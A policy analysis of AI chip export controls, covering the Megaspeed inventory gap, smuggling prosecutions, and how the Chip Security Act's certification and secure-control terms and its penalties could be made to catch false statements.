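Megaspeed, which was spun off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road, rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. Between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips. Crypto News Navigator takes these figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a trade-data firm. More than half the chips, at least 68,000, were from Nvidia's advanced Blackwell line, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centers. Bloomberg's summary of its investigation, which appears in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, puts the total gap at tens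 of thousands of chips.

In October 2025, a letter from Senator Cotton's office cited a report that American officials had visited a Malaysian data center and found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. The same report described near-empty Megaspeed offices in Malaysia and Singapore.

Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that the company had visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and suspended shipments after learning that it could not open certain boxes at one site. It is unclear whether the officials saw the same boxes. Suspending shipments was sensible, given what the manufacturer's boxes contained in the server case.

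The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after it spotted suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. It asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the next month. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. The Justice Department had announced no charges against Megaspeed by early December 2026.

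On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a license to send them American technology and will probably be refused. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. This is a judgment about risk, not a finding that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, has asked why the listing took so long.

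In a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Megaspeed said that its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. It has also hired outside lawyers to carry out an internal investigation.

### Why finding chips does not settle the question

On 29 October 2026 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its chips "and counted every one". That could be true even if most of the chips were in China. A count of deployments covers only chips installed at sites Nvidia knows about, so it misses any that went to a warehouse, an undeclared site or another country.

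The gap could also have innocent causes:

- Nvidia's teams may have visited before some of the chips arrived, or before Megaspeed had installed them.
- Megaspeed may have other data centers that Nvidia did not visit.
- It may have lawfully resold some of the chips.
- If it shipped chips from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries' customs services could have recorded them, so the import total would count them twice.

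Another visit to the same server halls would not show which explanation is right. An inspector would have to start from a list of the chips Megaspeed received and ask to see particular ones. If Megaspeed had received 68,000 Blackwell chips and 60,000 were missing, checking three serial numbers picked at random from that list would almost certainly reveal a missing chip. Sampling chips from the racks would never reveal one, however large the sample, because it would include only chips that are present.

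Huang said in November 2025 that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". If Nvidia's staff sampled from the chips present, they could have discovered that some were fake or belonged elsewhere, but not that chips were missing.

Nvidia's sales records would not give an inspector the whole list either. The customs data reportedly show another batch of Blackwell chips arriving in autumn 2025, several months after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Megaspeed may have ordered them earlier or bought them from someone else. An inspector would therefore need to combine Nvidia's records with those of server makers, resellers and customs.

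### What Huang told Congress

Leaders of two House committees questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But he said he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold the company, did not know or recall what checks Nvidia had made on it, and did not know why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. That last answer fits poorly with his testimony about the boxes.

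The hearing was closed, and the committees had not yet released a transcript. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, but had not specifically said they were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

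Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them, though he still did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted any. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he had told the truth about counting the chips, he replied that he had "made statements that were truthful", according to International Business Times UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'*.

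Senator Warren accused Huang of lying. In her opening statement (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), she said that Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly" turning up in data centers and at a data center project in Shanghai. Matching the serial numbers of chips in Shanghai to Megaspeed's purchases would be much stronger evidence of diversion than the gap in the count. Nvidia could also help settle the matter by publishing how many chips it sold, how many it counted, and which sites it visited and when.

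Dan Traficonte, a researcher at Northeastern University, told CBS News that Nvidia could have done everything within its ability and a customer could still have got away with smuggling. That is plausible, and it means Nvidia's checks can't clear Megaspeed. Nvidia also had conflicts of interest. It profited from the sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him.

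### Smugglers who never offered a site to inspect

An inventory needs an approved address and an owner who is supposed to have the chips, and Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, gave inspectors neither. His company, Hao Global, had been inactive for ten years when he began using it to buy Nvidia chips from a North Carolina supplier in October 2024. He ran it from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a license, then shipped them through Singapore and Malaysia with false paperwork.

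Hsu never obtained a license, so BIS had no approved foreign site to visit. A supplier might have stopped the deal by visiting Hao Global's office before the sale or asking where its money came from. The company had almost no assets, yet it received more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China, prosecutors said in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Prosecutors estimate that chips worth about $50 million reached China.

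Federal prosecutors announced charges against two other men at the same time. They accuse one of them, Fanyue Gong, of having workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the relabeling in New Jersey on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million in equipment the next day. Anyone searching the warehouse for Nvidia's name would have missed the relabeled chips. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, says buyers had obtained the chips by falsely claiming that they were for users in the United States or in countries that needed no license.

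The second man, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabeled chips and told them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. An inspection report is weak evidence if the smuggler chose the inspector. In December 2025, both men were in custody and the charges against them were still unproven.

Another case suggests that checking a buyer in advance can work. The Justice Department says that a man named English ordered servers in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The designer of the chips for 600 of the servers tried to verify the end user but could not, and the purchase never went through. In April 2024 English allegedly tried again with a second Thai company and a signed end-user certification, and that deal also failed. The record contains charges, not convictions, but because the chips never shipped, nobody had to search for missing servers.

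### What to look for and what it costs

No authority has credited an inventory with starting any of these investigations. Commerce noticed suspicious activity at Megaspeed, and an undercover agent watched the relabeling in New Jersey. In a separate server-fraud case, Singapore's police acted on an anonymous tip. Inspectors should therefore look for signs of deception as well as missing serial numbers, and compare what they find with tips, bank transfers and trade data.

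The costs below are rough estimates before travel and again use the Congressional Budget Office's average staff cost.

| Failure | Sign it leaves | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy servers with convincing labels | Expensive servers sitting unused in a warehouse; disturbed stickers | Switch on or open a random few, and run device attestation on those that work | Half an hour per server, plus a technician and a power supply |
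| An auditor who favors the customer | Photos from the customer in place of a visit; gifts or entertainment | Have someone outside sales choose two auditors shortly before the visit and pay all their expenses | About $5,300 for a second auditor's week |
| Sales managers who get holds lifted | Shipments resume while questions remain open | Let only the head of compliance lift a hold, and report each decision to BIS | Little staff time, but some delayed sales |
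| False leases | More servers than the site could power | Contact the landlord and the electricity company directly | A few hours |
| A count that covers only some of the chips | Imports or sales far above the number counted | Draw serial numbers from every seller's records and ask to see those chips | Several days to combine the records, if sellers will share them |
| Boxes that nobody may open | A refusal, or boxes still sealed months after delivery | Count the contents as unverified and suspend shipments until someone has tested them | Half an hour per server, plus lost sales if the boxes prove genuine |
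| A front company | A dormant business, an empty office, or payments far beyond its means | Visit the office and identify the source of the money before the sale | About $430 for two officers, at 25 visits a week |
| Chips relabeled before export | An unknown brand on expensive hardware | Read the identity stored in the chip, and check that the named maker exists | Minutes if the chip is running; longer in a warehouse |

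## What a U.S.-headquartered company must be able to certify

A company that runs data centers abroad certifies in writing that it can account for its chips. The Commerce Department relies on this statement, without requiring an outside visit to the site, because the company has the chips under secure control. How much assurance the certification provides depends largely on a few undefined terms in the Chip Security Act.

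### The clause and how it has changed

The July 2025 U.S. House draft introduced the certification option, and an August 2025 House discussion draft kept it almost word for word. The June 2026 amendment lets more companies sign the certification but makes them responsible for more.

| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Term for the periodic statement | Certification | Attestation |
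| Who may sign | A company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiaries | The same, or another entity that Commerce judges reliable |
| What the signer states | All covered chips are accounted for | The same |
| What the company must keep "continuous and sufficiently secure" | Control and operation | Control, operation, repair and disposal |

The company periodically states that its covered chips are accounted for, and separately states that it maintains secure control over them. Under the U.S. House amendment, Commerce must determine that the company "verifiably certifies" its control. Read literally, this requires Commerce to decide whether the certification could be checked, not whether the company has control. An official could therefore approve a company with well-organized paperwork without testing any of it. Commerce could prevent this by requiring its staff to check a sample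 of the evidence before approving a company, and again whenever the company changes its landlord or takes on a partner.

The clause doesn't make clear how the control test applies to the new category of "reliable" signers, because the test still mentions only the U.S.-headquartered company and its subsidiaries. If Commerce judged a Japanese cloud company reliable, that company might be able to sign only for chips that an American company controls. Or it might not have to meet the control test at all, which would make certification easier for a foreign company than for an American one. It would be safer for Commerce to apply the same test to every signer.

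The amendment doesn't define "headquartered" or "subsidiary". Many export rules also consider where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, but this clause doesn't, so a company run from California and owned by a foreign group might qualify. The clause also doesn't say how much of a business an American company must own for that business to count as its subsidiary.

The wording on repair is also ambiguous. The company must keep repair secure "to the extent" that it or a subsidiary does the work or directly supervises it. The drafters may have meant that the company must do or supervise all repairs, but the words could also mean that it is responsible only for the repairs it does or supervises. Under the second reading, the certification would not cover a chip sent to an outside repair shop. Because a fake repair is a good way to hide diversion, Commerce should close that gap in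 its regulations.

### Accounting for "all" chips

"All" could mean the chips at one site, under one license, or everywhere the company operates abroad. The widest meaning is the hardest to abuse, because a company that certified only its Malaysian site could hide missing servers there by bringing in others from Thailand.

It also creates a problem for honest companies. Suppose a cloud company has 500,000 chips abroad and can't account for one in 10,000 of them. That is a good record, but 50 chips are still missing, so the company can't truthfully certify that it has accounted for all of them. A company that had never checked for missing chips might sign anyway. Commerce should therefore accept certifications that list exceptions, and follow up on those chips rather than treat the exceptions as a failure.

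For the hypothetical Malaysian data center with 90 unexplained chips, a statement specific enough to check might read:

> At 8 a.m. on 30 June, our ledger listed 10,224 covered chips at this site. Our staff identified 10,096 of them by serial number. Another 38 were absent for reasons documented in other companies' records, attached as Annex A. We cannot account for the 90 chips in Annex B. We also found 16 chips that were not in the ledger. We list them in Annex C with what we know of their origin.

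An inventory count shows where chips are only at the time of the count. If the Commerce Department wants the company to certify that nobody has diverted a chip since the last certification, the company will need records for the whole period, because a count in June can't show that six servers were somewhere else in April.

### What secure control could require

Each word in the control test has an easy reading and a demanding one, and the amendment leaves the choice to Commerce.

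| Word | Easy reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiably | An officer signs a letter | The company attaches records and lets BIS or an auditor check them at the site |
| Continuous | The company has control on the day it signs | Since delivery, nobody else has had a chance to remove a chip unnoticed |
| Sufficiently secure | Ordinary commercial security | Protection against the company's own staff and contractors as well as burglars |
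| Control | The company owns the chips | It also has physical custody and decides who can administer the servers |
| Operation | The data center carries the company's name | The company's employees run the servers and know who uses them |

The demanding readings are much closer to what a verifier needs. To meet them, a company would have to produce several kinds of evidence.

**Title** is the easiest to show, with an invoice or a bill of sale, but it is the weakest evidence, because a company can own servers it never sees and fully control servers it leases from a bank. The important fact is who can lawfully order someone to move the chips, so the company should also hand over its leases and loan agreements. If a lender can seize the servers after a missed payment, the agreement should require the lender to tell the company and BIS first, and to obtain any license it needs.

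**Physical custody** depends on who employs the guards, holds the keys and can open the loading dock. The company should be able to list everyone who can enter the server hall. A reviewer can then compare that list with the payroll and door records, looking especially for former employees whose badges still work.

**Administrator rights** determine who can change what the servers report about themselves. A customer who rents a whole server often gets full control of its operating system. The company can still keep control of the server's management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine, reinstall its software and read its hardware details. If a customer or a local contractor has the controller's password, the company can't rely on the serial numbers the server returns. The company should list every account with this level of access and say who uses it.

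**Removal approvals** are probably the most useful records. No server should leave the building until two people have approved its removal, at least one of whom works somewhere else and reports to a different manager. A reviewer can test this by picking 20 removals from the chip ledger and asking for the approvals. The reviewer should then do the same for 20 departures from the guards' gate records, because a thief would probably not have made a ledger entry.

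**Logs** from doors, cameras and administrator accounts are of little use if the site's manager can edit them. The simplest solution is to copy them within minutes to a system that only headquarters can change.

Subcontractors may include guards, cleaners, movers, repair shops and scrap dealers. Their contracts should require them to follow the company's removal rules, keep records by serial number and show those records to BIS. If a company can't get its scrap dealer to agree to these terms, it can't certify that it has secure control of disposal.

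No company will have perfect coverage. A camera system that works 99.9 percent of the time is still off for almost nine hours a year, long enough for a few people to load several servers onto a truck. So "continuous" could sensibly mean that the company records every gap and then checks that nothing is missing, rather than that nothing ever breaks. For that check, a team of four could read every server label at the Malaysian site within a working day.

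Commerce will also have to decide whether "operation" covers who uses the chips. The June amendment directs it to look for mechanisms that can show whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows mentions only diversion. If "operation" meant only keeping the servers running, a company could certify a data center where every chip was in place even if a Chinese developer was illegally renting most of them. A list of large customers and their parent companies would help close that gap. The company should have this list anyway, because data centers are expected under the November 2026 rule to find out whether Chinese companies own or control their customers.

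### The case for accepting an American operator's word

The argument for certification is strongest when one company owns, houses and runs the chips. There is then no reseller who could invent a customer or distributor who could repack the boxes. The people who sign the certification are also responsible for the building where the chips are supposed to be, unlike the server makers and chip designers in recent smuggling cases.

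Such a company also has little to gain from smuggling. The roughly $3.2 million it could get for 90 chips is trivial for a large cloud company, and it could lose access to the chips its business depends on if it sold them. If it lied, American courts could reach its officers and most of its assets, whereas a shell company in Singapore may have no officers or assets that a court can find.

The company already keeps an inventory because it needs to know where its servers are to repair them, insure them and tell customers how much computing power is available. A certification would mostly use those records, and it could cover dozens of sites at once without requiring a foreign government's permission to enter. This matters for a bureau with so few officials abroad.

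### What a headquarters does not show

An American headquarters shows where a company's managers work and which courts have jurisdiction over them, but not who controls access to a server hall in Johor. Two of the smuggling cases involved American companies, Hao Global in Texas and Supermicro in California. A rule based only on headquarters could have accepted both, but neither could have met a serious test of control, because neither was running the chips it sold.

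Although a large company lacks a motive to divert chips, individual employees may have one. A site manager on a local salary could make more from selling six servers than from several years of work. Headquarters might then sign a false certification in good faith, relying on records the manager supplied. Approvals and logs from outside the site therefore matter more than the signature of a senior officer who has never been there.

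Foreign law also limits a company's control of its servers. A local court could order the company to hand them over to a creditor, or a government could seize them. The company could still certify its control up to the day it lost them, but it should have to report the loss to BIS promptly rather than in its next periodic statement.

Rentals are a further weakness. Here a cloud company does have something to gain, because a Chinese developer may pay well to use its chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now considers existing rules to cover chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data center's computing power remotely. BIS says they always covered such exports and advises companies that broke the rules to report themselves. An American operator could therefore have violated the export rules even if every chip is in its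 rack.

These objections are good reasons not to accept a U.S. headquarters as a substitute for control. They are weaker reasons to reject certification altogether, because Commerce can ask for most of the missing evidence.

### Four arrangements

The table compares four arrangements for the same 1,250 servers in Malaysia. It assumes that Commerce adopts the demanding readings.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who controls the building | Who administers the servers | Could an American company certify? |
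|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. cloud company's own site | U.S. company | U.S. company | U.S. company | Yes |
| Its chips in a rented hall | U.S. company | Landlord, except for the locked cage | U.S. company | Yes, if the lease is strict enough |
| Joint venture with a foreign partner | The venture | Often the partner | Either or both | Only if the U.S. company can block any removal |
| Chips sold to a foreign operator | Foreign operator | Foreign operator or its landlord | Foreign operator | No |

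#### The company's own site

The American company will probably own the site through a Malaysian subsidiary, which is fine because the clause covers subsidiaries. The company's own employees run the servers and approve removals. The main weak points are guards from a local security firm and chips sent out for repair.

Repairs could be harder to certify because a company normally returns a failed chip to the manufacturer, whose repair center it does not supervise. If Commerce required the company to supervise every repair, hardly any company could certify. A more practical rule would assign responsibility according to the ledger. The company would be responsible for the chip until the repair center confirmed receipt, and the repair center would be responsible after that.

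#### A rented hall

Many cloud companies rent space in someone else's data center and put their servers in a locked cage. The landlord supplies the power and cooling, and usually the guards and loading dock. Its technicians may also replace failed parts for tenants who have no staff nearby.

The American company can still have control of the chips, but only if the lease gives it more than a cage with a lock. The lease should include these terms:

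- The landlord can't hold or sell the servers if the tenant falls behind on the rent.
- The landlord enters the cage only with the tenant's approval or in an emergency, and reports every emergency entry the same day.
- Guards let no server out without the tenant's written release.
- The tenant has its own cameras on the cage and receives the landlord's door and gate records.
- BIS and its auditors may enter.

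After an emergency entry, the tenant should count the servers before it relies on the cage again. If the landlord's technicians routinely open servers and remove parts, the tenant has to supervise them or have its own staff do the work. A tenant with a standard lease and no employees in Malaysia would know only what the landlord told it, so it should not certify.

#### A joint venture

If the American company owns 51 percent of a joint venture and a Malaysian partner owns 49 percent, the venture is probably a subsidiary, though the amendment doesn't settle this. At 50 percent each, it would be doubtful. Either way, the shares don't show who runs the site. Foreign partners often contribute the land, the electricity contract and the local staff, so the minority owner may employ everyone with physical access to the site.

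If the partner's employees could remove a few servers without approval from anyone at the American company, the American company doesn't have control, even if it owns 90 percent of the venture. It could reasonably certify that it has control if removals need its approval, its own staff hold the administrator accounts, and the partner can't overrule those staff. The partners' agreement should also state what happens if they have a dispute, because the partner with the local staff may end up with the building.

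#### A sale to a foreign operator

Once an American company has sold chips, it no longer has custody of them and has no right to stop the new owner from moving them. A contract might let the company visit twice a year, and software might report the chips' location, but these provide useful evidence rather than control. The seller could instead arrange an on-site inventory, or the Commerce Department could decide whether the foreign operator is reliable enough to sign the certification.

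Companies may try to make a sale look like control. For example, an American company could keep legal title and lease the servers to the foreign operator for their whole working life. The operator would still have the keys and passwords, so this should fail the test just as a sale does.

An American AI developer that rents all the computing power in a foreign company's data center should also fail this test. The developer uses the chips and may have a strong interest in keeping them where they are, but it could not stop the owner from removing them when the rental ends.

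### Earlier rules that relied on companies' promises

Commerce has accepted companies' undertakings about AI chips before, with quite different conditions.

In 2024 BIS created an authorization for data center validated end users. An operator applied once, describing its owners, customers and security, and agreed to let American officials review its sites. Exporters could then ship chips to it without a license for each sale. The program was open to foreign operators, so approval depended on what BIS learned about each company rather than on where it was headquartered. The program's inventory logs and twice-yearly reports make it the closest precedent for certification under the Act.

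The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the location of a company's headquarters matter much more. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the rule split the validated end user authorization into two types. "Universal" users could build in many countries, within geographic limits, while "national" users received an allocation for one country. Both had to meet conditions on access and security. Only companies from the United States and a group of close allies could be universal users. A U.S. company with universal status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

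Those shares would have limited the damage from an unreliable certification. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put no more than 70,000 of them in Malaysia, whatever it certified. The Chip Security Act has no similar limit.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rescission also removed the data center authorization and its requirement to keep inventory logs, although National Law Review notes that the general validated end-user program remains. If Commerce wants the same records from companies that certify, it will have to issue a new requirement.

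Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, BIS agreed to consider licenses case by case for chips up to roughly the level of the H200. The exporter had to certify, among other things, that American customers had an adequate supply and that its sales of the product to China would not exceed half of its American sales. The Chinese buyer needed procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

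An exporter can easily verify its sales figures from its own books, but it is much less able to find out who is using a server in Shanghai. The laboratory could confirm that the chips were the licensed model before they left, but not what happened to them afterwards. The certification was therefore most reliable about supply, which has nothing to do with diversion, and least reliable about who used the chips. None of these requirements made an American company keep control of the chips.

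### How newer rules treat American operators

Current rules already favor companies with American headquarters in some places, but they don't require the same proof of control.

#### Southeast Asia and Brazil

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites the risk of diversion as its reason for requiring a license in Malaysia and four other countries. The bureau exempts chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, in effect treating an American headquarters as a reason to expect less diversion.

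The monthly reports that the exemption requires cover much less than a certification would. According to National Law Review, they must identify the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any other users, the product and its export classification, its computing performance, the quantity and the date. They don't have to include serial numbers, so BIS would learn, for example, that 10,000 chips had gone to an American company in Malaysia, but not which chips they were. A report about a shipment also can't show whether the chips are still there a year later.

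The exemption could also cover arrangements that would fail the control test. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to American "ultimate consignees or end users". If an American end user is enough, a shipment to a foreign operator might be exempt because an American developer rents the servers, even though no American company could certify the chips. The exporter should settle this with BIS before shipping.

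American companies get no similar exemption from the rule's worldwide limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. Data centers already providing a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one if they want to continue.

#### The United Arab Emirates

Holland & Knight reports that advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates need a license unless the government has approved every entity in the transaction in advance. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) traces the country's separate treatment to a July 2026 rule granting it "enhanced favorable treatment", and adds that BIS will presume approval for license applications for the Emirates.

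On that description, a U.S.-headquartered company would still need a license if it were unapproved or bought through an unapproved distributor. Requiring approval is a better starting point than relying on headquarters alone, because BIS can examine each company before approving it. But that examination covers the company only as it was at the time, so BIS would still need a later inventory or certification to find out whether the chips were where they were supposed to be.

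#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

This bill is one of two measures that congressional leaders plan to pass alongside the Chip Security Act. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 2 in January. The bill is mainly meant to restrict sales to China, but the Senate version would also give American operators a large exemption elsewhere.

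The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (Banks, Warren and colleagues, 2026) would let a "trusted United States person" send covered chips abroad without the licenses that two main sections of the export rules require. The exemption would not apply to chips going to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The chips would also have to remain under the "ownership and control" of the trusted company or its subsidiary once in operation. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act (text published by the Senate Banking Committee), used the same designation.

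To earn the designation, a company would have to meet these conditions:

- It has reasonable standards for physical security, cybersecurity, remote access, repair and disposal.
- It does not place a majority of its total computing power outside the United States.
- Owners based in countries of concern, such as China and Russia, hold no more than 10 percent of it in total.
- It checks its customers thoroughly.
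- It completes an annual audit or attestation covering the four conditions above.

Commerce would also have to include a preference for chips from factories that support American manufacturing, but the annual audit would not cover that.

These conditions are far more specific than the Chip Security Act's control test. Requiring both ownership and control would exclude a company that had sold its chips to a foreign operator, and probably one that only leased them from a bank. A joint venture's status would again be uncertain, because "subsidiary" has no definition here either. The ownership limit would stop a largely Chinese-owned company from qualifying by opening a headquarters in California.

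None of the bill's conditions requires anyone to count chips, and the phrase "audit or attestation" would let Commerce accept the company's word that it meets them. The control requirement applies only once the chips are in operation, so it might not cover servers stored in a warehouse. The alleged smugglers in the Supermicro case displayed their dummy servers in a warehouse. The majority rule is also looser than the Diffusion Rule's limits, because it would let a company with a million chips put half of them abroad, all in one country.

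The bill waives two license requirements, but the November limit on rentals to Chinese companies is in a different section of the export rules, 744.24, which the Senate text does not mention. A trusted company would therefore still need a license to provide computing power above that limit to a Chinese customer, unless the final bill changed this.

The exemption could differ in the final text. If Congress passes both bills, the duty to verify where chips are would still apply to chips exempt from licensing, because the Chip Security Act covers exported chips whether or not they needed a license. But those chips would have no license, which is the document that normally names their approved destination. Unless Commerce required the company to declare an address for each chip before it shipped, neither an inspector nor the company would have a fixed list to check against.

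The trusted-person standards would be due 90 days after enactment, about nine months before the final rule on chip security. Commerce could use them to define "sufficiently secure" and add three requirements they lack: a count by serial number, records for the whole period and proof of who can remove a server.

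## Making a false certification risky

A company can sign a certification whether it has counted all its chips, lost track of them, or sold some to smugglers. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on auditing export compliance, points out that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are statements a company makes about itself, and that a firm that intends to divert goods won't admit it in one.

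How much Commerce can learn from a signed certification depends on how likely it is to catch a company that lies and how much that company then loses. Suppose that 5 percent of companies are diverting chips. If every company signs, Commerce learns nothing, because the chance that any given signer is diverting is still 5 percent. If fear of the consequences stops half of the diverting companies from signing, while every honest company signs, the chance falls to about 2.6 percent. If it stops 90 percent of them, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent.

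### The legal exposure

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls already prohibits false or misleading certifications to Commerce in connection with any required report. It also covers false statements made "indirectly through any other person", so a site manager who sends false records to headquarters can break the law even if someone else signs the certification.

| Consequence | Maximum | What the government must show |
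|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | A violation, whether or not anyone intended it |
| Criminal penalty under the Export Control Reform Act | $1 million per violation and, for an individual, 20 years in prison | A willful violation |
| Criminal penalty for false statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Five years in prison, plus a fine | A knowing and willful falsehood about something material |
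| Forfeiture | The proceeds, the chips and any property used in the crime | A conviction for violating the controls |
| Loss of export privileges | 10 years after a conviction; no fixed limit as a civil penalty | A conviction or a civil violation |
| Temporary denial order | 180 days, renewable | An imminent violation |

Congress set the fixed civil amount at $300,000 in 2018, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the current figure. The amount normally rises every January, but the White House budget office canceled the 2026 increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. Criminal fines can exceed the $1 million maximum because a general sentencing statute lets courts impose up to twice the gross gain or loss from a crime.

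These penalties apply to people as well as companies. An officer who signs a certification they know is false can go to prison. After a conviction, Commerce can also extend the export ban to anyone connected with the convicted party through ownership, control or a "position of responsibility".

The temporary denial order is the fastest of these measures. BIS can issue one without first hearing from the company to prevent an "imminent" violation, which can mean one that is likely rather than about to happen. The order bars other businesses from taking part in exports with the company. A cloud provider that needs new chips every quarter might fear this more than a fine.

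### Which transaction sets the fine

The larger civil fine depends on the value of "the transaction that is the basis of the violation". That value is easy to work out for an illegal sale, but a certification isn't a sale, and it may cover chips the company bought years earlier.

Under its guidance on settling cases, BIS determines transaction value from invoices, shipping papers and similar documents. If those don't show a value, BIS may use the market value of the items or the economic benefit to the violator. For leased goods, it generally uses the value of the lease.

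At the hypothetical Malaysian data center, 90 of about 10,000 chips remained unexplained. Suppose the company had diverted them and certified that they were all there. At the $35,000 per chip used earlier, the maximum fine could be any of these:

- $374,474, if BIS could not tie the false certification to a transaction;
- $6.3 million, if the transaction was the diversion of the 90 chips;
- $700 million, if it was the original purchase of all 10,000.

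The second reading seems the most natural, since BIS could charge the diversion as well as the false certification. Commerce could remove the doubt by stating in its regulations that the fine must be based on at least the value of the falsely certified chips. It should also treat each periodic certification as a separate violation, so that a company faces a larger fine if it repeats a false certification over several years.

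Companies do not always pay the maximum fine. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted Chinese company. That was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transaction. In June, the German manufacturer Bosch, which had reported itself and cooperated, agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million of shipments to Huawei, or half their value. Both cases concerned exports without a license, so they are only a rough guide to how BIS would treat a false certification.

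### Lies, mistakes and willful ignorance

An officer could sign a false statement about the 90 missing chips in several states of mind.

In the simplest case, the officer signs the certification after reading the inspector's list of missing chips. That is a knowing lie, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that the Justice Department often pursues evidence of willful or knowing misconduct while BIS runs a parallel civil case.

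A certification may also be false because a clerk entered one delivery twice, which made the totals appear to match. If the officer had good reason to trust the records, the false certification is an honest error. BIS can still impose a civil fine, because the ban on false certifications doesn't require intent, but it can also send a warning letter or take no action.

An honest error in a certification can become a violation if the company discovers it and doesn't report it. Under BIS's *Part 764*, a certification is "deemed to be continuing in effect", and the person who made it must notify BIS in writing immediately on receiving information that would alert a reasonably prudent person to a material change. If a company signs on 30 June and finds in August that a repair center never received 12 chips, it can't wait until the next certification to report them.

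The hardest case is the officer who suspects a problem and avoids finding out. An officer might hear that the Malaysian count went badly and tell the site manager to send the list of discrepancies after the signing date. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that willful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge. An officer who was careless but never suspected a problem would not meet the test.

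Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* describes a May 2025 policy in which BIS warned companies dealing in AI chips against "self-blinding", its term for deliberately avoiding information that might reveal a violation. Self-blinding is difficult to prove because the evidence is often a conversation that nobody recorded.

The wording of the certification can make a lie easier to prove. If officers must state "I have read the list of discrepancies from every site", one who signs without reading the list tells a second lie, which is much simpler to prove than the first. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 takes this approach to financial reports by requiring chief executives and chief financial officers to state that they have evaluated their companies' internal controls. Each site manager should also sign for their own site, so that headquarters isn't the only party at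 risk.

Punishing honest errors harshly would be a mistake, because companies would stop looking for them. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, and deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason to increase it. Disclosure counts in a company's favor only if the company comes forward before the government learns of the problem from someone else and starts an inquiry. The company then has 180 days to file a full account, but that doesn't postpone its duty to correct the certification.

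### How likely detection has to be

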